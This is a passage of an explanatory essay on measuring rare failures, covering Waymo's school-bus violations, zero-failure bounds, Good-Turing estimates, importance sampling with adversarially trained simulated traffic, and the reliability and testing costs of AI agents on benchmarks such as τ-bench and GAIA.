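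If this means 3,000 encounters a week with buses that have their signals on, and 300 of them are in Austin, the 1.5 violations a week there would be a failure rate of one in 200 encounters. The zero-failure bound applies to encounters as well as miles, so ruling out a failure rate of p per encounter takes about 3/p encounters without a violation.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean encounters needed | School weeks in Austin | School weeks nationwide |
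|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 600 | 2 | less than 1 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 | 20 | 2 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 | 200 | 20 |
| 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 | 2,000 | 200 |

Two weeks without a violation in Austin would have shown that the fix had helped. Showing a tenfold improvement would have taken 20 weeks without one, which is more than half a school year.

Waymo's statement about citations covers roughly that long, about 20 school weeks from April to early November 2026. If Waymo's cars met Austin's buses as often as assumed here, a clean record would put the failure rate below about one in 2,000. That is good evidence of a large improvement, but the count starts just after the last citation, which makes the result look better than it should, and any software release since then may have changed the rate. Even at one failure in 2,000 encounters, the fleet would still pass a bus illegally every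 few days somewhere in the country.

The nationwide column is optimistic because some failures may go unnoticed. If the chance of noticing one is d, the bound becomes 3/(dn). In Austin, with a camera on every bus, d is probably close to 1. Koopman says that reports from Atlanta depend on people seeing the violations as they happen. If people notice one violation in ten, 6,000 encounters without a reported violation give the same bound as 600 encounters in which every violation would be noticed. Waymo can look for violations in its own cars' recordings, but it will find only those it recognises.

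Staged tests can add encounters, but not many. In December, the district lent Waymo seven buses for four hours, and Waymo brought two cars. If each car had approached a bus every two minutes, the session would have produced 240 encounters. Even with no failures, that would have ruled out only failure rates above one in 80, so a car that failed once in 200 encounters could easily have passed. The session was still useful for recording how different buses' lights look, which seems to have been its purpose.

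Miles driven would be a poor substitute for this count. On the same assumptions, the cars met one stopped bus about every 670 miles on average, but almost none at night or during school holidays. Over a ten-week summer break, a fleet driving two million miles a week would add 20 million miles to its record but almost no evidence of how it handles stopped school buses.

### Kinds of failure that nobody has seen

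Counting encounters only works for a kind of failure that someone has already identified, but a record of past failures gives some information about how many kinds are still missing from it.

The Good-Turing estimate uses the kinds that have appeared exactly once. Alan Turing and I. J. Good, two British mathematicians, developed it from their codebreaking work in the Second World War. If a test produced N failures, and N₁ kinds of failure appeared only once, then

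chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ N₁ / N

Suppose a fleet has 20 failures in 10 million miles. One kind happens seven times, another four times, two kinds twice each, and five kinds once each. The chance that the next failure is of a new kind is about 5/20, or 25%.

In the Poisson model, if a kind of failure has rate λ per mile, the chance that it doesn't appear in n miles is e^(−λn), and the chance that it appears exactly once is λn × e^(−λn). The expected future rate of failures from unseen kinds is therefore the sum of λ × e^(−λn) over all kinds. This sum equals the expected number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by n.

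In the example, that is 5 failures per 10 million miles, or one every 2 million. Even if the developer perfectly fixed all nine kinds it had seen, the cars would go only four times as far between failures. The estimate is rough with so little data. Its standard error is about 15 percentage points, so the true chance of a new kind could plausibly be anywhere from a few per cent to about half.

The answer also depends on how investigators classify failures. If they group all illegal passes of school buses together, the January violation looks like another case of an old problem, but if they classify by cause, the violation, in which a remote assistant gave a wrong answer, may be the only case so far of a new kind. Classifying by cause seems better for predicting what a repair will achieve, since a repair usually removes a cause, but it requires investigating each failure.

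Good-Turing estimates the rate of unseen failures in the software and conditions that produced the record, so it can't predict what an update will introduce. Even a complete list of Waymo's failures in July 2025 would have contained no information about a fault introduced by the August release.

### Koopman's heavy tail

In a 2018 paper, *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling*, Koopman argued that developers may not be able to make cars safe by driving them, waiting for failures and fixing each one. This process works well if most failures are of a few kinds. But if failures have a heavy-tailed distribution, with a huge number of kinds that are each extremely rare, developers will keep finding new kinds at almost the same rate however many they fix.

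Two cars could each fail once every million miles, one in 10 equally common ways and the other in 10,000. After 100 million miles, each would have failed about 100 times. The first car would almost certainly have failed in all 10 ways, and fixing them would remove nearly every failure. The second would have failed in about 99 ways, almost all of them seen only once, and fixing all of those would reduce its failure rate by about 1%.

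Before the repairs, the two cars fail at the same rate, so they would look equally safe by mileage. They differ in the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind, which is close to zero for the first car and about 99% for the second.

The argument is convincing if each kind of failure needs its own repair, but retraining on one strange obstacle may also help with others. Nobody outside the companies knows how often that happens, and the school-bus case shows that a change can also introduce a failure. Koopman concluded that a car needs to detect when it is in an unfamiliar situation and stay safe without understanding it. One way to do this is to stop and ask a person for help, as the Waymo car did in January, although the person gave the wrong answer.

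### The San Francisco power cut

Asking for help can also fail when many cars do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks a remote assistant to confirm before it proceeds. Waymo said afterwards that its cars had successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the requests came in faster than the assistants could answer, and cars waiting for a reply added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service in the city.

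Suppose the assistants can answer ten requests a minute and normally receive two. If a power cut raises the number of requests to 15 a minute, the queue grows by five cars a minute, and after 20 minutes 100 cars are waiting. A test of one car at one dark signal wouldn't reveal this backlog, because an assistant would answer immediately.

The school-bus fault also affected many cars, since they all ran the same software. Human drivers differ in this respect, though the district's police overstated the difference. An official told The Texas Tribune (2026) that people tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "The Waymos were not learning". According to figures Koopman quotes, about 98% of drivers ticketed in the first semester didn't get a second ticket. But if an average driver has about a 1% chance of a ticket, roughly 99% would avoid a second one even if they learned nothing from the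 first. Austin's violations fell from at least 10,000 a year to about 7,000 after the district installed cameras, which is better evidence that enforcement works.

Although the cars shared software, one car passing a stopped school bus in Austin didn't cause another to pass one in Atlanta. As long as the software stayed the same, the violations could still be roughly independent, and the Poisson model could describe them. The failures during the power cut, by contrast, were correlated because a single event stopped many cars together.

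Correlated failures give less information about the failure rate than the same number of independent ones. With 100 independent failures, the relative error of the estimated rate is 10%. If the failures come in groups of 20, there are only five independent events, and the error is 45%. If all 100 happened during one power cut, they are a single observation of how a power cut affects the fleet.

More miles don't solve this, because each power cut is only one independent trial, however many cars it affects. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in ten large power cuts will overwhelm its remote assistants, a company needs about 30 large power cuts without a failure. If each city has one every five years, a company operating in ten cities will wait 15 years, whether it has 100 cars in each city or 10,000. A larger fleet also puts more cars in the queue for remote assistance during each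 power cut.

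## Simulated traffic that makes rare dangers frequent

A simulator can stage a power cut or a sudden lane change as often as its operators like, without waiting for one to happen or hurting anyone. But if simulated traffic contains dangers only as often as real traffic does, the computer spends nearly all its time on uneventful driving. Owen (2018) shows in *Monte Carlo* that if an event has probability ε in each run, the relative standard error after n runs is about 1/√(nε). An error of 10% therefore takes about 100/ε runs, or 100 million for a one-in-a-million event. That many runs would produce about 100 failures, the same number needed for a 10% error in road testing.

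### Importance sampling

Importance sampling means testing rare events more often than they occur, then reweighting the results to recover the true rate. The estimated crash probability is

(1/n) × Σ f(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th simulated run, and f(xᵢ) is 1 if that run ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. The run has probability p(xᵢ) in ordinary traffic and q(xᵢ) in the test traffic. Its weight is the ratio p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), so a crash that the tester has made 1,000 times as likely counts as a thousandth of a crash.

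Imagine that another car cuts in dangerously close in one run in 10,000, and that the software crashes in one in 100 of those runs and never otherwise. The crash probability is then one in a million. If the tester makes the other car cut in on half of all runs, each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 20,000 runs there will be about 10,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes, which gives

100 × 0.0002 / 20,000 = 1 in a million

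The error is still about 10%, but the test took 20,000 runs instead of 100 million. To calculate the weight, the tester had to know how often cut-ins happen in ordinary traffic. Tesla's tests at difficult intersections lack that information.

A bad choice of q can be worse than no acceleration. Suppose pedestrians also step out in one run in 10,000, and the software hits one in 100 of them, so the true crash probability is two in a million. The tester concentrates on cut-ins and lets pedestrians step out in only one run in a million. Almost every test of 20,000 runs will give an estimate of about one crash in a million, half the true figure, with an apparent error of 10%. About one test in 5,000 will include a pedestrian crash, which has a weight of 100 and raises the estimate to 2,500 times the true figure. The estimate is still correct on average, but its variance is 50 times that of ordinary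 simulation with the same number of runs.

Owen gives a real calculation that went wrong in a similar way when he estimated the chance that a ten-task software project would take more than 70 days. When he made every task four times as long on average, one of the 10,000 samples had 43% of the total weight, and the whole set gave about as much information as five equally weighted ones. Lengthening only the four tasks that determined the finishing date reduced the variance about 1,200-fold compared with ordinary sampling.

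One safeguard is to draw some runs from ordinary traffic. If a tenth of the runs are ordinary, no run's weight can exceed 10. That would limit how much a single run could distort the estimate in the pedestrian example, but a test of 20,000 runs would still almost never include a pedestrian crash.

Choosing q is especially hard for driving because a run contains many decisions by many drivers, and the run's weight is the product of the ratios for all those decisions. If each altered decision raises the average squared weight by 10%, 100 altered decisions multiply it by almost 14,000.

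### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, say this growth in variance is why importance sampling had mostly worked only for short scenes with a few road users. Deep learning handles complicated scenes well, but they argue that it has trouble learning about dangerous moments, which are so rare that most driving data contain almost no information about them. They call this problem the curse of rarity.

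Part of this is the arithmetic that Kalra and Paddock had already set out for measuring rare events, but the part about how neural networks learn is new. At each training step, the computer averages over many examples to estimate how to adjust the network. Suppose that only a fraction ρ of the examples matter for safety, and that the others cancel out on average but still add noise. Liu and Feng prove that the variance of the estimate is then at least 1/ρ times as large as it would be if training ignored those other examples. If one example in a million matters, the variance is at least a million times as large.

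The proof assumes that ordinary examples change the network about as much as critical ones do. Liu and Feng think this is most plausible at the start of training, so the factor may be smaller once the network has learned ordinary driving. They suggest training only on critical examples, but someone has to identify them. Crashes alone aren't enough, because the network also has to learn from near misses how to avoid a crash.

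### Training traffic to challenge the car

The same research group at the University of Michigan used this remedy to build test traffic. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) had found that adding a few hostile manoeuvres to otherwise natural traffic could greatly reduce the miles needed without biasing the result. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to choose those manoeuvres.

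Reinforcement learning trains a network by trial and reward. In a preliminary experiment, the network controlled the eight cars nearest the tested car, chose one of 33 actions for each every tenth of a second, and received a reward whenever the tested car crashed. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress. The dense version discarded every moment without danger, which was 99.3% of the data, and joined the remaining moments together. With the rest of the training unchanged, it learned to cause crashes.

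A network trained to cause as many crashes as possible could concentrate on one unlikely kind, which would make its estimate of the crash rate poor. The ideal test traffic would consist entirely of crashes, in the same proportions as on the road, but building it would require already knowing the crash rate. For the main experiments, the researchers therefore penalised crashes with large weights, which pushes the network towards the kinds of crash that contribute most to the true rate. They also had to keep the traffic that generated the training data fixed, because the final estimate came out too low when the network learned from traffic it controlled.

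In the basic simulation, a car drove 400 metres along a two-lane highway. It crashed about once in 6 million runs in ordinary traffic and once in 310 in the trained traffic. The researchers counted the runs needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence:

| Test | Runs in ordinary traffic | Runs in trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
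| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 |
| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

In the first row, crashes became 20,000 times as frequent, but the test became only 2,100 times faster. The speedup was smaller because the weights were unequal, so the test needed about 290 crashes in the trained traffic to reach the required precision, compared with about 30 in ordinary traffic.

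A reduction in runs this large would help in choosing between versions. Detecting a 20% improvement takes about 950 failures across the two versions, or 6 billion runs of ordinary simulation at this car's crash rate. If the weights were equally uneven, simulation with the trained traffic would take about 3 million runs.

The real car was a Lincoln MKZ hybrid running Autoware, an open-source driving system. It drove on a highway track and at Mcity, the university's urban test track, while a computer added virtual cars to its view of the road, so crashes with them did no damage. The claimed speedup ranges from 1,000 to 100,000 times, and the top of that range comes only from these track tests. The comparison relies on a calculated figure of 25 million tests, because nobody could drive that many on a track. A sample of 117 tests could also easily miss a kind of crash that the trained traffic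 rarely produces, and the stated precision wouldn't account for that error.

Feng and colleagues call the method unbiased, meaning it gives the same result on average as their simulation of ordinary traffic. They checked this against 234 million ordinary runs on the two-lane highway. At the measured crash rate, those runs contained only about 37 crashes, so the rate estimated from them had a standard error of about 16%. This check can rule out a large bias, but not a bias of 20%.

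### The behavioural safety assessment

The Michigan group also developed a test that an outside body could apply to a car without knowing how its software works. A first version appeared in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the later version, which has two components.

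Like a driving test, the Behavioral Competency Test checks particular skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in, at several levels of risk. The level depends on how hard the tested car must brake to avoid a collision, compared with human drivers in recorded traffic. The car fails a skill if it collides even once. The Driving Intelligence Test puts the car in continuous simulated traffic and estimates its crash rate by importance sampling. At each dangerous moment, the simulator picks the vehicle most likely to cause a crash and makes its risky manoeuvres more likely, while the others drive normally.

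*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) applied both tests to Autoware.Universe, the latest version of Autoware. Autoware.Universe passed on 6 of 14 skills. It handled traffic lights and pedestrians at crossings without a collision, but in 79% of cases it hit pedestrians who crossed elsewhere. It also failed on unprotected left turns, where it crashed in under 3% of cases. The testers deliberately included many difficult cases, so these percentages aren't rates per encounter on the road.

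In the Driving Intelligence Test, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated Mcity. Its estimated crash rate was 3.01 per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate of 3 per million miles. The test also exposed a fault that left the car stuck in a roundabout after another car entered at a particular relative position. Autoware's developers fixed the fault.

Software that crashes once every 332 miles hardly needs accelerated testing, since ordinary simulation would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles. The 2023 highway simulation was a better test of the acceleration because the car there crashed only about once every 1.6 million miles.

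Autoware's results in the two studies are also hard to reconcile. The 21 million ordinary tests calculated for Mcity in 2023 imply about 1.4 crashes per million tests. For that to match the 2026 rate per mile, each test would have to be less than a metre long. Both the software and the way the simulator made human drivers crash had changed between the studies. It is hard to tell how much each change contributed, so someone comparing the two numbers could easily attribute to the software a difference that came from the simulated traffic.

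The group also tried the method on real cars. A Tesla Model 3 running FSD 12.5.5 faced a dummy car turning across its path and a dummy child crossing the road, five times each, and avoided both every time. Even if these ten cases had been a random sample of such encounters, avoiding a collision in all ten would rule out only failure rates above about one in four. Liu and colleagues present these runs as showing that the test works on a commercial car, not as an assessment of Tesla. In another test, Autoware drove a real Lincoln MKZ among virtual cars and hit one that ran a red light.

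### Errors that more runs cannot remove

Importance sampling estimates the crash rate in the simulated traffic, so any mistake in how that traffic is modeled carries over to the estimate. If real drivers cut in three times per 10,000 runs instead of once, the earlier estimate of one crash in a million should have been three in a million. Increasing the number of runs from 20,000 to 2 million reduces the sampling error from 10% to 1%, but the estimate stays near one in a million.

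Comparing two versions in the same simulator removes some of this error, but it can still rank them in the wrong order. Suppose that per million simulated miles, version A has two cut-in crashes and one pedestrian crash, while version B has one cut-in crash and 1.5 pedestrian crashes. B looks better, with 2.5 crashes to A's 3. But if real pedestrians step out three times as often as simulated ones, A would have 5 crashes and B 5.5, making A the safer version. This reversal is most likely when an update swaps one fault for another, as Musk described at Tesla.

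Simulated traffic is most likely to be wrong in the rare, dangerous situations that matter. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, point out that traffic recordings often contain only typical behaviour. They therefore estimated the probability of rare events with a theory of how people make decisions with limited information and attention. The theory can fill gaps in the data, but the estimate then depends on the theory holding where there is little data to test it.

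Situations missing from the model never appear in the simulation, and no weight can correct for them. Simulated traffic without school buses would have shown no errors around them in Waymo's software, either before or after the faulty update. The 2023 study varied the roads and the behaviour of other vehicles but left out weather. In the 2026 study, the researchers gave Autoware the position of every object, so the crash rate doesn't include accidents caused by failing to detect something.

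The simulator can also fail to make the right dangers frequent. The 2026 method judges whether a manoeuvre is dangerous by using a model of a human driver in place of the tested software. If a situation is easy for people but hard for the software, the simulator won't make it more common. The final estimate can still be correct on average, but finding such failures takes about as long as in ordinary traffic. This may be a serious limitation, since Liu and colleagues cite a finding that over 90% of self-driving crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

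### Checking a simulator against the road

A simulator's validity depends on its use. *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* (2024) uses the term "validity domain" for the operating conditions under which a simulation model is accurate enough. A braking model that is accurate on dry roads may not be accurate on ice, and combining several accurate models can introduce new errors.

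Liu and colleagues checked their traffic by measuring how often simulated human drivers crashed at Mcity. The drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of Michigan crash data. The mix of crash types was also similar to Ann Arbor's.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had tuned the simulator to crash statistics. Each simulated driver sometimes fails to notice one of the six nearest vehicles for a while, and the researchers adjusted how often this happened until the mix of crash types matched the real one. A better check would use crash data not used in the tuning. Even then, the total could be correct only because errors cancel out, for example if too many drivers are distracted but they all recover too quickly. The researchers had no real-world data to compare with the simulator's traffic density, speeds or waiting times.

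Any check on rare events requires records of them. At three crashes per million miles, measuring the human crash rate to within 10% takes about 33 million miles of driving. For a type that makes up 1% of crashes, the same precision takes about 3.3 billion miles. Police records cover that much driving, but they rarely describe the seconds before a crash in the detail a simulator needs.

Detailed recordings of traffic contain few dangerous moments. The cut-in test is based on 11,701 recorded cut-ins, a large sample of ordinary behaviour. But the most dangerous 1% includes only about 117 cut-ins, and only about one would be as extreme as a one-in-10,000 event.

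A company with a long driverless record can compare the simulator's predictions with its own crashes, but serious crashes are too rare for a precise comparison. Waymo's three serious crashes in 271 million miles are statistically consistent with a prediction of anywhere from one to eight crashes over that distance. A new company has no such record when it needs to decide whether to remove the driver.

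### Sifakis and the problem of coverage

Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist at the Verimag laboratory in France, objects to treating simulated mileage as evidence of safety. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) accepts that miles measure exposure but argues that they have little value unless the developer also shows which situations they covered. Li and Wang (2023) made a similar argument in *Simulation-based Validation for Autonomous Driving Systems*, and added that tests should look for traffic violations as well as accidents.

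Engineers can measure how much of a conventional program their tests have run, for example by counting the lines executed, but nobody has an equally useful measure for driving. Ten road layouts, ten kinds of weather, ten traffic densities and ten manoeuvres by another car make 10,000 combinations, before counting different speeds and distances. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) proposes a sensible requirement for any measure of coverage: two sets of tests with the same coverage should give the software about the same score.

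Supporters of scenario-based testing answer that testers don't need to try every combination. They can select representative and safety-critical situations instead of relying on total mileage, as *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) describes. If a car can stop for a vehicle that cuts in 10 metres ahead, it should also manage at 20 metres. The Behavioral Competency Test likewise assumes that a car that passes one case will pass similar ones, and in the cut-in test it sets the chance of a hidden failure among them to zero. The stated confidence in each skill depends on that assumption.

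Sifakis replies that driving software doesn't reliably behave this way. He cites simulation experiments in which software that succeeded in a difficult situation failed in an easier one with fewer obstacles. Autoware's roundabout fault supports his concern, because it appeared only when the two cars were in a particular position relative to each other, so nearby test cases could all have passed.

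Sifakis goes too far when he says that random testing can't provide sufficient evidence even with a very large number of simulated miles. If situations come up as often in the simulation as they do in real traffic, a random sample estimates the crash rate without anyone having to list them. His objection is much stronger when nobody has shown that the frequencies match, which is the usual case. Coverage doesn't solve that problem either, because a developer that has tested 95% of the situations on a list still needs to know how common each one is and how often cars meet situations that aren't on the list.

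Scenario tests also need a standard for deciding which crashes count against the software, because simulated drivers can force collisions that nobody could avoid. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained hostile traffic to cause crashes that a careful and competent driver would have avoided, as judged by a reference driver from a United Nations regulation. In city traffic, 88.7% of the resulting crashes met that standard, about twice the share for the best earlier method they tested. Two other reference models gave 79.7% and 97.1%, and the share under the UN standard fell to 57.5% at roundabouts. The method helps developers find faults worth fixing, but these percentages don't measure how often such crashes would happen on the road.

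### World models

World models, a newer kind of simulator, learn from recorded driving to generate what happens next in response to the car's actions, often as camera images. They could test the software's vision, which the Michigan group left out, as well as its decisions. Liu and colleagues name NVIDIA's Cosmos as a possible addition to their test, though they say reproducing human driving accurately over long periods is still a significant challenge.

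The images a model generates can look convincing without being useful evidence. A tester might ask for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night and get a daytime scene with only cars. The model might also make a vehicle appear from nowhere, and any resulting crash would be due to a fault in the simulator. *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate counts for the conditions a tester requested, those the model produced, and those that gave valid evidence once duplicates and artefacts were removed.

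They tried this with DriveArena, a platform that combines simulated traffic with generated images. Of 360 requests covering two driving systems and six sets of conditions, 304 produced complete evidence and 56 produced only partial evidence. A second set of routes gave 74 complete results out of 80. These figures measure whether the simulator produced usable tests, which is a much lower standard than matching the real frequency of dangerous behaviour. If the simulator fails more often on difficult requests, discarding the partial results would make the driving systems look safer than they are.

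Cui and colleagues suggest stopping a test once new runs add little coverage and reveal almost no new kinds of failure, and the failure probability is known to within a narrow range. This rule is better than stopping after a fixed number of simulated miles, but it can still miss rare failures. If the last 300 independent runs revealed no new kind of failure, the chance of finding one in the next run could still be as high as 1%.

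The failure probability also applies only to the situation the tester requested. If the software hits the pedestrian in one of every 100 generated rainy-night crossings, the tester still needs to know how often pedestrians cross like that on real rainy nights to estimate its crash rate. That frequency has to come from road data, because the world model only generates the crossing on request.

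## Measuring the reliability of software agents

A software agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a database, to carry out a task over many steps. It can be tested on a copy of a real system, such as an airline's booking database. The copy behaves much like the original, and the agent's mistakes in it harm nobody. But measuring rare failures takes many attempts, and each attempt costs money and needs a reliable check of whether the agent succeeded.

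### Tasks, tools, rollouts and graders

The tester gives the agent a task and a set of tools, then lets it work until it finishes or reaches a limit on time or length of text. One complete attempt is called a rollout. A grader, usually a program, marks the rollout as a success or a failure.

In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline. A simulated customer asks for a refund or a different flight, and the agent has to apply the airline's rules and make the right changes in the database. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that involve browsing the web, reading files and several steps of reasoning. SWE-bench Verified gives the agent real bug reports from software projects and grades each repair by running tests on the code.

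Many benchmarks report only the share of tasks an agent completes when it attempts each task once. Suppose agents A and B both score 60% on 100 tasks. A completes the same 60 tasks every time and never completes the other 40, while B has a 60% chance of completing any given task. A company could give A the 60 tasks it handles and leave the rest to staff, but it would have to check everything B did.

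### Succeeding every time

Pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds on all k repeated attempts at the same task. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass^k = p^k

Pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds on all k attempts, and pass@k is the probability that it succeeds on at least one. For an agent with a 90% success rate and eight independent attempts, pass^k is 0.9⁸ ≈ 43%, while pass@k is 99.999999%. Pass@k suits problems where someone can recognise the right answer among several wrong ones, but it is a poor guide to an agent that issues refunds, which must get each one right.

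To estimate pass^k for one task, the tester runs it n times, counts c successes, and calculates the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes:

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

With seven successes in eight attempts, the estimate for pass^4 is 35/70, or 50%. The tester then averages the estimates over all tasks.

The 43% figure holds only if every task is equally hard. If an agent always succeeds on half its tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the rest, its average is also 90%, but its pass^8 is 58%. If it always succeeds on 90% of tasks and never on the others, its pass^8 is 90%. An agent with a 90% average can therefore have a pass^8 anywhere from 43% to 90%.

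Real agents fall between these extremes. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a τ-bench result in which an agent's success rate fell from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when it had to succeed on all eight attempts. If the tasks had been equally hard and the attempts independent, the rate would have fallen to 1.7%, so the agent must have been very consistent on some tasks.

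*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements from the evaluation nonprofit METR, describes a similar pattern for GPT-5. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on each of the mixed tasks, its average success rate is 50% and its pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task, is about 33%. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 would be about 0.4%.

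METR runs each task six times, so an agent that "always" succeeds at a task has succeeded six times out of six. An agent with a 90% success rate on a task has a 53% chance of doing that. At 95% confidence, six successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate as high as 39%. Six runs are therefore too few to show that an agent is reliable on any one task, although METR's runs can show that tasks differ a lot in difficulty.

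### The Princeton reliability study

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It ran 165 tasks from GAIA and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench five times each, with identical instructions.

They also tried five paraphrases of each task, since a customer might write "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". In other runs they made tools fail with a probability of 20%, or changed the names and formats of the data. After each task, the agent had to rate its own confidence. From all this they calculated twelve measures in four groups:

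| Group | What the measures cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, same kinds of action, same order of actions, and similar cost and time across runs |
| Robustness | Success despite faulty tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher on successes than failures, and a score that combines both |
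| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

The overall reliability score averages the first three groups. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide a rare but severe violation.

Over the two years of releases, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Newer models' confidence was closer to their average success rate, but on GAIA they were no better at telling which of their answers were wrong. Most models coped well with broken tools, but rewording a request could change the result. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

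Rabanser and colleagues switched off the random choice of words where the model allowed it, but results still varied between runs. They attribute this to sources such as tiny rounding differences that depend on how busy the server is. Over a long task, one different word early on can lead to a different series of actions.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores. The newest models it covers are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so it doesn't include the GPT-6 or Claude Fable models. All four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

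Part of the gap between accuracy and reliability comes from how the study defines reliability. If p is the share of runs on which an agent succeeds at a task, its outcome consistency is

(2p − 1)²

Outcome consistency is 1 for an agent that always succeeds and also for one that always fails. The least accurate agent on the tracker completed 16.7% of tasks and scored 0.80 for consistency, while an agent that completed 71.1% scored only 0.71. An agent that goes from always failing at a task to succeeding half the time becomes more useful, but its consistency drops from 1 to 0. Pass^k doesn't have this problem because it counts only successes.

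Robustness also had little room to improve, since every agent scored between 0.84 and 0.99. Comparing the rise in accuracy with the rise in the overall score is therefore somewhat unfair to the newer models. The finding that agents often fail on tasks they have completed before is more direct and doesn't depend on this comparison.

Five runs is also a small sample for measuring consistency. An agent that succeeds exactly half the time should score 0, but with five runs it averages 0.2, because chance makes the agent look more consistent than it is. The study's original formula instead understated consistency, scoring any task 0 unless its runs all succeeded or all failed. Readers of the preprint noticed the error, and the researchers corrected it.

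The safety results are even less precise for rare events. Five runs of 26 tasks make 130 attempts, so even if an agent committed no severe violations, the zero-failure bound on its rate of severe violations would be about one in 43 attempts.

### What a rollout costs

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public comparison of agents hosted at Princeton, cost about $40,000 for 21,730 rollouts across nine models and nine benchmarks, according to Hugging Face. That is about $1.84 per rollout. Each agent had only one attempt per task. Eight attempts per task would have cost about $320,000.

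Showing a 99.9% success rate at 95% confidence takes about 3,000 rollouts without a failure, by the zero-failure bound, which would cost about $5,500 at HAL's average price. Some tasks cost far more per rollout. The most expensive GAIA evaluation cost $2,829 for 165 tasks, or about $17 each. PaperBench, which tests agents on replicating machine learning papers, costs about $466 per paper, including grading.

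| Success rate to show | Clean rollouts | At $1.84 each (HAL average) | At $17 each (most expensive GAIA run) | At $466 each (PaperBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | $550 | $5,100 | $140,000 |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | $5,500 | $51,000 | $1.4 million |
| 99.99% | 30,000 | $55,000 | $510,000 | $14 million |
| 99.999% | 300,000 | $550,000 | $5.1 million | $140 million |

Hugging Face puts the cost of training a leading language model at $50 million to $100 million. A company that spends this much can afford a $550,000 test, but most university groups can't. For long tasks like PaperBench's, showing that an agent is 99.999% reliable could cost more than training the model.

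Comparing two versions of an agent costs even more. If the current version fails on 1% of tasks, detecting that a new version completes 20% more tasks between failures takes about 52,000 rollouts of each, by the same formula as for Tesla's interventions. At HAL's average price per rollout, testing both versions costs $190,000. If the current version fails on 0.1% of tasks, the same comparison costs $1.9 million.

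These figures assume independent rollouts on representative tasks, so they don't hold when an agent repeats the same few tasks. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and an agent always succeeds on a third, always fails on a third, and succeeds half the time on the rest. One attempt per task gives an average score with a standard error of 5 percentage points. Eight attempts per task cost eight times as much but reduce the error only to 4.2 points. One attempt at each of 800 different tasks would cost the same as those eight attempts per task and reduce the error to 1.8 points.

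Measuring pass^k still requires running the same tasks repeatedly. But 300,000 rollouts without a failure, spread over τ-bench's 26 checked airline tasks, would provide almost no evidence about how an agent handles a kind of request those tasks don't include. Similarly, testing a car on Tesla's list of difficult intersections can't reveal a fault that occurs on an easy road.

The price also depends on the scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and manages its steps. On a web-browsing benchmark, one combination of scaffold and model cost $1,577 and reached 40% accuracy, while another cost $171 and reached 42%. A developer that chooses a cheaper scaffold can run many more tests for the same money, but the results apply only to that scaffold and model together.

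### Why agent tests resist compression

Testers can shrink many older, static benchmarks, in which a model answers each question in a fixed set once. Hugging Face cites work that cut the computation needed to run HELM, a large collection of such tests, by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. Another project replaced 14,000 questions from a general knowledge test with 100 and still estimated scores on the full test to within about 2%.

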